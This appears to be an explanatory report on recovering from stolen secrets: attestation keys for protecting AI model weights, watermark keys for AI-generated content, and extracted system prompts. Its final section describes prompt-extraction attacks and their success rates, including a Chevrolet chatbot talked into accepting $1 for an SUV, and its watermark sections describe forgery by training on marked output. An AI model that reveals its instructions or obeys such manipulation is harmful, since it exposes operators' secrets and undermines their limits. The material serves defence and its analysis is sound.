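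People who work on AI safety have proposed using attestation to protect model weights. A developer could keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to machines that prove they are running approved software. That software would answer users' questions but never export the weights. Data centre staff, or a hacker who had taken over the operating system, would then see only encrypted data.

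Other proposals would use attestation to verify how people use AI chips. If governments agreed to limit the training of very large models, inspectors would need evidence of what each data centre was doing. Chips could sign statements about the programs they were running, which would let inspectors check compliance without reading the owner's code or data.

Anyone who obtains an attestation key can defeat both kinds of proposal by signing false statements on an ordinary computer. They could pose as an approved machine and receive the weights, or report a permitted job while running a forbidden one.

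### How Intel recovers from a flaw

Intel calls the components that its protections depend on the trusted computing base, or TCB. It can update some of them, including firmware, but Intel's technical notes on attestation describe others, such as the processor's logic, as immutable. When someone finds a flaw in a part that Intel can update, Intel begins a "TCB recovery":

1. Intel writes a patch. This is often new microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Computer makers then include the patch in an update to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine.
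2. The patch raises the processor's security version number.
3. The processor derives new keys for attestation from the new version number and a secret built into its silicon. Firmware with an older version number cannot derive them.
4. Intel issues certificates for the new keys, and publishes data that tells verifiers which versions are current.
5. Verifiers reject machines that still report an old version.

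An attacker who used the flaw to steal an old attestation key cannot work out the new one, because that requires the secret in the silicon. TCB recovery therefore avoids the weakness of the key-update method that NIST forbids. Because of the version number, machines whose owners never update can only prove that they are running old firmware.

The procedure can be slow. Genkin and Garman report in *SGX.Fail*, a presentation of their team's research on SGX, that computer makers released the necessary BIOS updates between 37 and 329 days after a flaw became public. Owners then had to install the updates and restart their machines.

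Intel also gives verifiers a long grace period. It disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, and verifiers that requested the "early" data could start rejecting unpatched machines that day. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows that verifiers on the standard setting will not receive that data until 10 February 2027. Intel allows the delay because immediate enforcement could cut off a large share of a service's users, who may still be waiting for the update. But during that year, verifiers on the standard setting will treat machines with publicly known flaws as up to date.

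Some companies never reject old machines. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on computers, used SGX to protect the keys for AACS 2, the successor to the copy-protection system described earlier. CyberLink could not realistically require film buyers to update their BIOS, so it accepted machines that reported old versions. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the research team's website SGX.Fail, describes how the researchers took the attestation keys from an outdated computer and ran part of the player's software outside the enclave. The server could not detect this and sent them the AACS 2 keys. Intel had patched the processor flaw they used, but the patch gave no protection while CyberLink continued to accept unpatched machines.

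A developer protecting model weights is in a better position than CyberLink. It can send the weights to a limited number of professionally run data centres and require them to install each update before they receive anything. It may still have to wait for the computer makers to supply an update, or take some servers out of use until it arrives.

### One master secret for a whole network

TCB recovery can restore trust in a machine, but it does not protect secrets the machine has already leaked. In 2022 this became a serious problem for Secret Network, a blockchain that processes confidential transactions. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared among many independently run computers, called nodes, that each keep a copy. Secret Network encrypts its record and lets nodes decrypt it only inside SGX enclaves.

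Every enclave held keys derived from the same random 256-bit number, the consensus seed. The network had used one seed since its launch in 2020 and gave it to any new node with an acceptable attestation. Anyone who extracted the seed could therefore decrypt every confidential transaction the network had processed.

In December 2021, Intel learned of a processor flaw that could reveal secrets inside enclaves. The flaw became public the following August. The SGX.Fail team bought an inexpensive PC with an affected processor, registered it as an ordinary node for less than a dollar, and extracted the seed.

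| Date | Event | Days since the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| 9 August 2022 | Researchers publish the processor flaw | 0 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network's developers block all new nodes | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | They eject vulnerable nodes, and begin to admit unaffected hardware | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's TCB recovery lets verifiers reject unpatched machines | 112 |
| 1 March 2023 | The network starts using a new seed | 204 |

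Intel originally planned its TCB recovery for 7 March 2023, which would have been 210 days after the flaw became public. Secret Network's developers blocked new nodes within days of hearing from the researchers, without waiting for the recovery.

The block stopped anyone else from registering a vulnerable machine to get the seed, but neither the block nor ejecting the vulnerable nodes could help against people who already had it. An operator might have saved an encrypted copy on a vulnerable machine, and could extract the seed later without connecting to the network.

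Nobody can be certain whether this happened. Secret Network (2022) said it was confident that no data had leaked, because fewer than 5% of nodes had been vulnerable and it had linked nearly all of those to the researchers or to known operators. The SGX.Fail team replied that an attacker could have prepared a vulnerable machine without leaving a trace on the blockchain, and advised users to assume that their past transactions might be exposed. The researchers' caution seems justified, because registration records show who joined the network but not what they did later with the data on their own machines.

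The new seed protected only later data. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that earlier data remained encrypted under the first seed, and that each new node received both seeds so that it could read the whole record. A thief who broke into a new node could therefore still have read the old transactions. The developers planned to re-encrypt stored data under newer seeds, but they could not do this for copies people had already downloaded.

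A network can reduce this harm by changing its keys often and destroying the old ones. Oasis, another blockchain project, describes an upgrade that can rotate the keys for stored data every day. The upgrade also makes the keys for past transactions irretrievable unless users keep extra information, which gives those transactions a form of forward secrecy.

Crews (2022), in *A Formal Foundation for Recoverability*, calls a related goal "bounded lookback", which means limiting how much past data a break can expose. He added key rotation to EnclaveDB, a database that runs in an enclave, and measured how much it slowed decryption. Rotation also requires someone to re-encrypt any old data people still need under the new key before destroying the old one, and a large archive may need this many times.

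### Secrets fixed in silicon

Nikon can send a camera a new certificate over the internet once it has fixed the firmware, and Secret Network gave its nodes a new seed through a software upgrade. Neither method can replace a secret built into a processor at the factory. *SGX TCB Recovery* (Anati, 2016), a set of Intel slides, describes a "provisioning key" embedded in each processor. The processor's ability to prove its identity depends on this key.

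TCB recovery assumes that this built-in secret is still safe. Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, reported that he had read the root provisioning key out of an Intel processor after several years of work. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* called an attack unlikely in practice. But if an attacker obtained a processor's built-in secret, a new version number would not shut them out, because they could derive each new key as the processor does. The remaining option would be to revoke that processor's certificates, and its owner would have to buy another processor.

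Recovery is also impossible if the flaw is in a part of the hardware that Intel cannot update. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. In its announcement about the research, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope, meaning that it does not promise protection against them. SC Media reported that AMD took the same view and that neither company intended to issue a fix. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the responsible part of the processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that the flaw therefore lasts as long as the hardware.

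A verifier cannot reject the affected machines by their version number, because they already have the latest one. Replacing them all would be extremely expensive, and the replacements would need a different design.

How much this matters for AI depends on who controls the building that houses the chips. A developer who rents servers from a large cloud company can rely on the company's guards and locked rooms to keep strangers away from the processors. Attestation still helps that developer against hackers who break in over a network. Inspectors verifying how a government or company uses its own chips have a much harder problem, because the owner they are checking can open the machines in private and may have a strong reason to do so. The inspectors would need another way to detect tampering, such as seals, cameras or visits, before they could rely on the chips' reports.

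The Ritual essay also distinguishes checking results from keeping secrets. When several independent operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has falsified the result, but any one of them can leak a secret they all hold. Spreading work across more sites could therefore make a computation easier to check, but each additional site that holds a model's weights gives thieves another target.

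Since nobody can repair the processors, defenders have restricted which ones they trust. Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes in 2025, drew up a list of trusted nodes, and changed its seed again in case someone had already used the attack. It also planned to admit machines that could prove they were in a known cloud company's data centre.

Intel has published a more general mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A server's operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular identity number. If the operator suspects that someone has stolen the machine's attestation key, it can perform a factory reset, which gives the machine a new number and invalidates the old endorsement. A verifier that requires a current endorsement will then reject forgeries made under the old number. The operator can therefore replace the machine's identity even though it cannot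 repair the hardware. When the Ritual essay appeared, the mechanism was optional and the tools for using it had not been released. The operator must also guard the machine after the reset, because anyone who gets physical access can repeat the attack.

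## Secret keys for watermarks

A watermark, unlike a camera's signed credential, can survive a screenshot. AI companies now use watermarks widely, partly because the EU's AI Act requires companies serving the EU market to mark AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

The key for a text watermark can be a random number, which makes it as easy to replace as an access key. Recovering from a compromise is harder because the provider cannot change text it has already released, and copies of that text will still carry the old key's pattern.

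### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known text watermark is the green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes this as follows:

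1. The software combines the secret key with the preceding token and feeds the result to a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a "red list", which contains the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. The model then picks as usual.

If δ is 4, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the two were equally likely before, the model now picks the green one 98% of the time. But if a red token had a probability of 99.99%, the model still picks it more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where several tokens would do about equally well, and it may be too weak to detect in a short or strictly factual passage.

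The detector uses the same key to reconstruct the lists, and counts how many tokens in a text are green. Suppose the text has T tokens, of which G are green. Someone who writes without knowing the key will use about γT green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector computes how many standard deviations the count is above that average:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens by chance on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector finds 80, z = 4.9. A detector that flags texts with z above 4 should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts.

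A simpler variant called Unigram uses one green list throughout. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out that the secret key in such a scheme is the green list. An attacker who works out which words the model favours has therefore found the key.

### Removal and forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark to pass off AI-generated text as human, or forge one to make text from elsewhere appear to come from the provider. Removal does not require the key. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) ran watermarked text through two paraphrasing programs. With a single key, the weaker program removed the watermark from 2% of texts in one scheme and 13% in another, while the stronger program removed it from 90% and 94%. A stolen key would make removal more efficient because the attacker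 could run the detector and stop editing once the score was low enough.

A stolen key helps an attacker most with forgery. With it, a thief can make any model, including one with no safety training, write text that carries the provider's watermark. Aremu and colleagues give the example of someone who produces text promoting violence and makes it appear to come from a respectable company's model.

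Forged watermarks can also discredit genuine material. In 2026 a watermark helped expose a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. Someone who can add the same watermark to a real photograph can use the public's trust in the detector to get the photograph dismissed as AI-generated.

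An attacker can learn to forge a watermark without stealing the key by collecting the provider's responses and training another model to reproduce their patterns. Aremu and colleagues tested this against SelfHash, a green-list variant in which the lists depend on several tokens. They counted a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful. With 100 or fewer responses, the attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. With 10,000, they succeeded 79% of the time if the attacker had the provider's model and 63% if the attacker had a weaker one.

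The provider may well not notice the attack, because collecting 10,000 responses can look like ordinary use, and a single-key detector can't distinguish a failed forgery from any other unwatermarked text.

### What happens when the provider changes the key

Suppose a provider rotates its watermark key every Monday:

1. It draws a new random key, and its servers use that key for every response from then on.
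2. The previous week's responses are already in emails, essays and web pages. They still carry the old pattern, which the new key cannot detect.
3. The provider keeps the old key in its detector, and tests each text with both keys.
4. The following Monday it adds another. After a year it has 52 keys to test, and after five years it has 260.

Each additional key increases the chance that a human text will score highly by luck. A detector with one key and a threshold of z = 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of human texts. At the same threshold, 52 keys would raise this rate to 41%, and 260 keys would raise it to 93%.

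To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% with r keys, the provider has to reduce the rate for each key to 1 − 0.99^(1/r). This is the Šidák correction, which assumes that the tests are independent. The table shows its effect on a watermarked text in which 40% of the tokens are green, with γ = 0.25.

| Keys tested | False-positive rate per key | Threshold for z | Tokens needed to detect half of such texts | Tokens needed to detect 95% |
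|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 45 | 146 |
| 52 | 0.019% | 3.55 | 105 | 244 |
| 260 | 0.0039% | 3.95 | 130 | 282 |

The average value of z grows with the square root of the text's length, so raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.95 means a text has to be (3.95/2.33)² ≈ 2.9 times as long for the detector to catch it half the time. To catch it 95% of the time, the detector needs a text about 1.9 times as long. Detection rates fall most for short texts. With one key, a detector would catch about 62% of 60-token watermarked texts, but with 260 keys it would catch only 13%.

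Actual detectors may do worse than this. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false positives than the formula predicts. When Aremu and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 1% of unwatermarked texts, it flagged 2.0% with SelfHash and 0.3% with Unigram. A provider should therefore check its threshold against human writing. This takes a lot of text when there are many keys, because with 260 keys, for example, each one should flag only about 1 human text in 26,000.

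The provider can keep the threshold lower by rotating less often. If it changes the key every three months, it will have 20 keys after five years and a threshold of 3.29. However, with a longer cryptoperiod, each theft casts doubt on more text, and attackers have longer to collect responses marked with the same key. Aremu and colleagues note that nobody has a principled way to decide how many responses to release before changing the key.

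If someone can show when a text was written, the detector needs to test only the keys from around that date. This could eliminate most of the tests for a dated news article or a student's assignment, but not for an anonymous text that could come from any year.

Computing time is a smaller problem for text, since testing each key takes microseconds, but it can be a serious one for images. The Tree-Ring watermark, for example, requires the detector to run the image generator in reverse.

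### Content marked with a stolen key

A stolen watermark key is harder to revoke than a stolen access key because the detector still needs it to recognise text that the provider's model has already watermarked. If the provider leaves the key in the detector, forgeries made with it continue to pass, but removing it means the detector no longer recognises the genuine text either.

As with a stolen signing key, only independent evidence of a text's date can then distinguish genuine content from the thief's forgeries. The thief cannot have forged a text that a web archive saved before the theft. But a text that first appears afterwards may still be genuine, since people often publish text months after a model writes it. A camera's credential can include a trusted timestamp, but the green-list scheme has no equivalent.

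The provider can also keep its own record of what it generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google's image watermark, describes storing a compact numerical summary of each generated image. The provider would accept an image as its own only if it carried the right watermark and matched a stored summary. Someone who stole the watermark key could then pass off a new image only by also making it resemble one in the records. However, the records cost money to keep, and false matches become more common as the records grow. Gowal and colleagues therefore expect providers to delete old summaries after a set time, which would remove this protection from the images those summaries described.

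### Choosing among several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues propose a way to make a watermark harder to learn from samples. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the provider keeps r keys in use and picks one at random for each response. The detector tests all r keys, with the threshold raised by the Šidák correction. It labels the text as not the provider's if it detects no key's watermark, as genuine if it detects exactly one, and as a forgery if it detects two or more.

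The attacker sees responses marked with different keys and does not know which key marked which response. A model trained on the mixture tends to reproduce traces of several watermarks, and the better it learns them, the more keys its output tests positive for.

Aremu and colleagues derive a limit on how often such an attack can succeed. Suppose a forgery has the same probability, p, of triggering each key, and the outcomes for different keys are independent. There are r ways to choose the one key that fires, it fires with probability p, and the other r − 1 all stay silent with probability (1−p)^(r−1). The chance that the detector accepts the forgery is therefore

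r · p · (1−p)^(r−1)

This is largest when p = 1/r, where it equals (1−1/r)^(r−1). With four keys, the limit is 0.75³, or about 42%.

Under these assumptions, collecting more responses cannot raise the attacker's chances above the limit, because the formula does not depend on how many have been collected. Adding keys lowers the limit only slightly, from 50% with two keys towards 37% with very many. In practice, the attacker's chances can be much lower, because it is hard to hit the ideal value of p without knowing the keys. If p is 0.9 and there are four keys, the chance of acceptance is only 0.4%.

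The experiments compared forgery with one key and with four:

| Test | Success with one key | Success with four keys |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that average patterns across responses, on four text watermarks | 64–87% | 15–26% |
| Attacks that train a model to imitate the responses (distillation) | 74–82% | 1–6% |
| Averaging attacks when the provider also mixes four kinds of text watermark | 67–75% | 9–13% |
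| Averaging attacks on Tree-Ring images | 100% | 2% |

The text figures count only harmful forgeries, while the image figures count any forgery the detector accepts. The image test was preliminary. Requiring exactly one key to match contributed much of the improvement. In one SelfHash test with four keys, forgeries succeeded 50% of the time when the detector accepted any match and 26% when it required exactly one.

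The assumptions behind the limit may not hold exactly. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding which key marked each response does not make the outcomes independent or equally likely. In one of their tests of Unigram with two keys, forgeries succeeded 56% of the time, above the limit of 50%. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the result is a reason not to treat the limit as a guarantee.

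The defence weakens considerably if the attacker can sort the responses by key and learn from one group. When Aremu and colleagues gave an attacker 500 labelled responses for each of four keys, forgery succeeded 59% of the time, and with 5,000 per key this rose to 65%. Attackers who had no labels and had to group the responses by word patterns succeeded 62% of the time against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. Their success against SelfHash fell to 1% or less when they did not know how the watermark was configured, but Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a provider should not rely on keeping the configuration secret.

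Random selection also does not protect against key theft. A thief who has any one of the four keys can use it alone to mark text that the detector will accept. The provider then has to rotate keys, which is more burdensome with a pool because keys accumulate faster. Replacing four keys every week leaves 208 keys after a year, as many as replacing one key every week would leave after four years.

The method does improve the provider's chances of noticing an attack. A text that triggers two keys is evidence of tampering, whereas a failed forgery against a single-key detector leaves no such evidence. If each forgery has a 30% chance of triggering several keys, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten independent forgeries will do so. The provider still has to find and test those texts. Innocent people can also trigger several keys by combining passages from different responses, so Aremu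 and colleagues recommend that a person review these cases before anyone alleges forgery.

With four keys, however, the detector rejected about 3% of genuine texts, compared with none with one key. The method also does not protect against an attacker who reverses the meaning of a genuine response by inserting a word such as "not", because most of the text still carries a single valid watermark. Some attacks can copy the Tree-Ring watermark from a single image, and selecting keys at random does not stop them.

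### Watermarks that anyone can check

A green-list detector needs the secret key, so anyone who can run the detector themselves can also forge the watermark. If a provider gave the key to newspapers, schools and regulators so they could check texts, a thief could steal it from any of them.

Providers can avoid this by running the detector as a service. The user submits a file and gets an answer, but never sees the key. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media and fact-checkers, and for some businesses. OpenAI has a checker for images, audio files and PDFs that anyone can use.

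Opening the service to everyone also helps attackers. A forger can submit many attempts and publish only those that pass, and someone removing a watermark can keep editing until the detector no longer finds it. The random-key defence assumes that attackers cannot use the detector. If the detector is open to everyone, they could discard every forgery that triggered several keys before the provider's staff had reason to look at it. A provider can limit how many files each user submits, but an attacker may open several accounts.

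A public-key watermark would remove the secret from the detector. The provider would embed a digital signature in the content, and anyone could check it with a public key, as they check a camera's signature. Copying the detector would not help anyone forge the watermark. Gowal and colleagues mention this kind of public detection as a future goal for SynthID.

Such a watermark would also make it easier to keep checking for retired keys. Human writing would almost never contain a valid signature by accident, so a detector could test hundreds of old public keys without needing longer texts. But if someone stole the private key, the provider would again need to know when content was generated to tell old genuine content from new forgeries.

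One disadvantage of putting a digital signature in a watermark is the signature's size. SynthID-O, a version of Google's image watermark offered to partners, holds 136 bits, while many ordinary digital signatures take 512 bits. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes 2,420 bytes, about 142 times what SynthID-O can hold. A short paragraph of text can hold far less than an image.

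A signature is also meant to fail if anyone changes the message, whereas a watermark has to survive cropping, compression and light editing. If the signature tolerates edits, an attacker can alter the content within that tolerance and keep the provider's signature, but otherwise the watermark is trivial to remove. Gowal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fairoze and others whose title refers to the difficulty of making a watermark both robust and publicly detectable. A public detector also lets people test unlimited attempts to remove the watermark, because the provider can't slow them down.

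Other cryptographic watermarks, whose detectors may still need a secret key, are designed so that no attacker with realistic computing power can forge the watermark without the key, even after seeing many marked responses, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. This is a much stronger guarantee than the 42% limit on random selection with four keys. However, Aremu and colleagues argue that these schemes may be less efficient or less robust than the simpler watermarks that providers already use. The schemes also do not prevent forgery once an attacker has stolen the key.

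### SynthID and the companies that use it

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. In the text version, the model draws several candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities, and the key and the preceding tokens determine which candidate wins a knockout tournament. Google uses SynthID in its Gemini models and has released the code for the text version, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The text method is public while the key stays secret, as Kerckhoffs recommended.

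The image version is harder to change. An encoder network adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and a decoder network checks for it. Both learned their behaviour in training, so Google might have to train a new encoder if an attacker learned to imitate the current one. Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. Google can update the decoder at any time, but the decoder has to keep recognising marks from every earlier encoder. Gowal and colleagues warn that one version may therefore "inherit" the weaknesses of another.

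In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny said they had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip its watermark from AI-generated images or add it to other pictures. Weatherbed (2026) reported Google's denial in The Verge article *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, and answered the headline's question with "Kind of, but not really."

Aloshdenny described both stripping the watermark and adding it. If people could only strip it, Google's detector would miss some AI-generated images, but a positive result would still be evidence that an image came from Google. If they could also add it reliably, a positive result would no longer show this, and a new encoder would not restore confidence in images marked with the old one.

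OpenAI adopted SynthID for its images on 19 May, five weeks after the dispute. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup in case a file loses its C2PA metadata. OpenAI extended SynthID to audio on 31 July. On 5 October it announced that it was expanding its content-marking work to text in the EU, but did not name the method in the announcement. Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text for Claude.

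Several companies use related watermarks. If two of them shared a key, a thief who stole it from one could also forge the other's watermark, and both would have to rotate the key at the same time. The detector also couldn't identify which company's model had produced a given output.

Anthropic says that it has its own key for text watermarks, and that if another company's AI used a watermark, it would have a different key. OpenAI says that its image checker looks for SynthID watermarks that originate from OpenAI and is not designed to detect content from other companies. Google and OpenAI must therefore have some way to tell their marks apart, but OpenAI does not say whether they use separate keys.

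Gowal and colleagues describe an arrangement in which Google offers the watermark as a service. Customers share one system, and each customer's images carry a different hidden message, called a payload. Payloads would identify which customer an image came from, but they would not necessarily contain the damage if someone learned to imitate the shared encoder. An attacker who could also choose the payload might be able to forge any customer's mark.

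Outsiders also cannot easily find out how often a company changes its keys. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's watermark from its responses, without the key. The published test he used found nothing in any of ten initial configurations, even though Anthropic says the model carries a watermark. He showed on an open model that a small difference in how the software treats the prompt can hide a working watermark from this test. A redesigned test found a shift in Claude's word choices that was much weaker in two models without announced watermarks. But Claude refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the conditions he was comparing, and the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance.

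Such tests work only if the keys stay fairly stable while the tester collects responses. Anthropic has not published how often it changes its keys, so people who rely on the watermark cannot tell how much text would be in doubt if someone stole a key.

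## Extracted system prompts

A system prompt gives a model its role, the rules it must follow and the tools it can use. The model needs this text in readable form whenever it answers, so encryption cannot hide it from users, who may be able to get the model to repeat it. A watermark key is easier to keep secret because it stays in the software around the model, so no user can get the model to repeat it.

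### Why a model can reveal its prompt

A model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents it has looked up as one stream of tokens. Labels mark which part came from the developer and which from the user, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are a convention that nothing in the model's design enforces. Companies train their models to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's when they conflict. Training makes this likely but cannot guarantee it, so a model might still follow a request to repeat its system prompt.

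In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of three small open models to find out why prompt extraction works. As a model writes, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much the token influences the next one. When an extraction succeeded, the model had given far more weight to the attacker's request than to the developer's instruction to keep the prompt secret. The difference was small in the model's raw scores, but the exponential step that turns scores into weights greatly increased it.

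A model reveals some of its system prompt even without an attack. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that a model uses the role and restrictions in its prompt to answer innocent questions such as "How can you help me?"

Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code from each model. It succeeded at least once with 296 models. Another 17 could not be tested, and the remaining 50 did not reveal the code, including the newest Claude, GPT-6 and Grok models on the list. These 50 may still reveal it under a method that nobody tried. The code also had no meaning, and a model might respond differently if it recognised the secret as a password.

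Deployed applications did no better. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 of them on six commercial platforms, and 1,064 leaked their prompts. About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an instruction not to reveal them, so such instructions often fail. They may still help, because the 136 applications that did not leak may have used them more often.

### A password, a rule and a tone of voice

Suppose an invented shoe shop, Larkfield, gives its customer-service chatbot this system prompt:

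> You are the support assistant for Larkfield Shoes. Be warm and brief, and apologise once if an order is late. To look up an order, log in to the database with the password tern-4410-mv. Approve refunds under $200, and pass larger ones to a member of staff.

A user gets the chatbot to repeat its entire system prompt. Larkfield may not notice, because the leak looks like any other chat. Larkfield can search its chat logs for the password, which should never appear in a reply. Searching for the refund rule would be less useful, since the model may have reworded it or quoted it to an honest customer. Larkfield might also find out when somebody publishes the prompt. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of prompts extracted from more than 30 AI products.

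The password is the most dangerous part of the prompt to lose, but also the easiest to replace. Larkfield can set a new random password in minutes, and the database will then reject the old one. The remaining harm comes from any customer data the thief has already copied. But if Larkfield puts the new password in the prompt, the next person who extracts the prompt will get that too.

Some developers make the mistake of putting access secrets, such as keys for outside services, in their system prompts. Yang and colleagues found such secrets in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. One popular travel-planning application had the key to its map service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense.

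Larkfield cannot make the refund rule secret again, because any new prompt has to include the same policy. The attacker still knows to claim $199. Larkfield could lower the limit to $150, but that would change how it treats honest customers, and anyone could find the new limit by asking for a few refunds. The leak is more harmful if only the prompt enforces the limit, because an attacker who knows the rule can then try to get the model to ignore it.

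The instructions on tone never needed to be secret, because every customer sees the result. Larkfield has nothing to replace or revoke here. An impostor could copy the style to make a fake Larkfield chatbot more convincing, but they could already do that from a few ordinary conversations.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes system prompt leakage in its top ten for language-model applications. Its entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It argues that the real risk comes from storing a password in the prompt or relying on the model to decide who may do what, rather than from disclosure of the text. It adds that attackers who never see the wording can still work out many of the rules by using the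 application and watching how it responds.

Larkfield could follow this advice as follows:

1. The customer logs in through the website, and the server records which account they are using. The model cannot change this record.
2. The database password moves to a program that the model cannot read. The model can ask that program to look up an order, and the program returns only orders that belong to the customer.
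3. When the model asks for a refund, the program checks that the customer paid for the order, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is under $200. It also checks the customer's total refunds for the month, so that an attacker cannot collect a large sum in small pieces.
4. The program sends any larger request to a member of staff.

The prompt can still mention the $200 limit, so the chatbot can explain it to customers. But an attacker who persuades the model to approve a $5,000 refund gets nothing, because the program rejects the request. A leaked prompt then contains little that Larkfield would need to recover.

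In 2023, a customer instructed a Chevrolet dealer's sales chatbot to agree with anything they said, and it accepted an offer of $1 for a new Tahoe, a large SUV. Serpa and colleagues, who list this among other incidents, say that the vendor took the chatbot down. A program that compared the offer with the price list would have rejected it.

Ordinary code can compare a refund with a limit, but it can't easily detect whether a reply is offensive or gives medical advice. For rules against such replies, OWASP recommends a separate system that inspects the model's output. That system is often a classifier, which attackers can also learn to bypass.

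### How well defences prevent leaks

The easiest defence is to tell the model not to reveal its prompt, but tests of this have given conflicting results. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a plain instruction greatly weakened every attack tested, but none of the attacks was designed to get around a defence. *Just Ask* (2026) tested commercial models through their public interfaces. Its best instruction, which included detailed knowledge of the attacks, reduced extraction by only 18.4%.

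*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) describes an automatic search for better wording. One model proposes protective text to add to the end of the prompt, and the software tests each proposal against 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions. The model then uses the best results to write new proposals. If someone discovers a new attack, the developer can add it to the tests and run the search again. This restores the defence but does not make a leaked prompt secret again.

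Other methods filter the model's replies or replace the prompt. PromptKeeper looks for statistical signs that a reply contains the prompt, and generates a new reply if it finds them. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the prompt with a substitute that makes the model behave similarly but reveals little to someone who extracts it. Yang and colleagues compared these with their own method, AREA, which keeps the prompt and adds learned numerical values that strengthen the model's attention to the instruction not to reveal the prompt. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Another model assigned them on a scale of 1 to 10.

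| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptKeeper leaked much less on the other two models, with scores of about 2.5, but the quality of their replies fell further. Prompt Obfuscation also performed badly in a realistic test with a long prompt full of rules, the kind a company might most want to hide.

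AREA has the best balance in the table, but it weakened against a persistent attacker. Yang and colleagues gave this attacker an unrealistic advantage by selecting the attempts that came closest to the true prompt. After 90 rounds the model was leaking related content, mostly as paraphrases. A paraphrase of a rule such as Larkfield's refund limit is as useful to the attacker as the original wording.

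### Whether any defence helps after a leak

Suppose Larkfield installs one of these defences after its prompt leaks. A filter would stop the chatbot from repeating the prompt, but the attacker already has it. A substitute prompt would not help either, because it has to make the chatbot behave as before, so everything the attacker learned about the rules would still be true.

Larkfield could at least detect that it has a problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which checks a user's whole session for suspicious patterns. It caught 91–100% of extraction attempts, with false alarms on at most 3.4% of harmless traffic. At that rate, a service with 10,000 harmless queries a day could block up to 340 of them. AdvGuard checks only queries, not replies, so it can't determine whether a leak has already happened.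 It also doesn't cover attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts.

A marker string provides more direct evidence. The developer puts a random string in the system prompt, and software raises an alarm if the string appears in a reply. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this with 11,000 prompts that they had confirmed could extract a chatbot's instructions. The standard versions in two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, caught at most 1% of each type of attack. When Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the system prompt telling the model to include the string only if someone asked for its instructions, Rebuff's check caught 41–94% of attacks, depending on the type, and about 72% overall.

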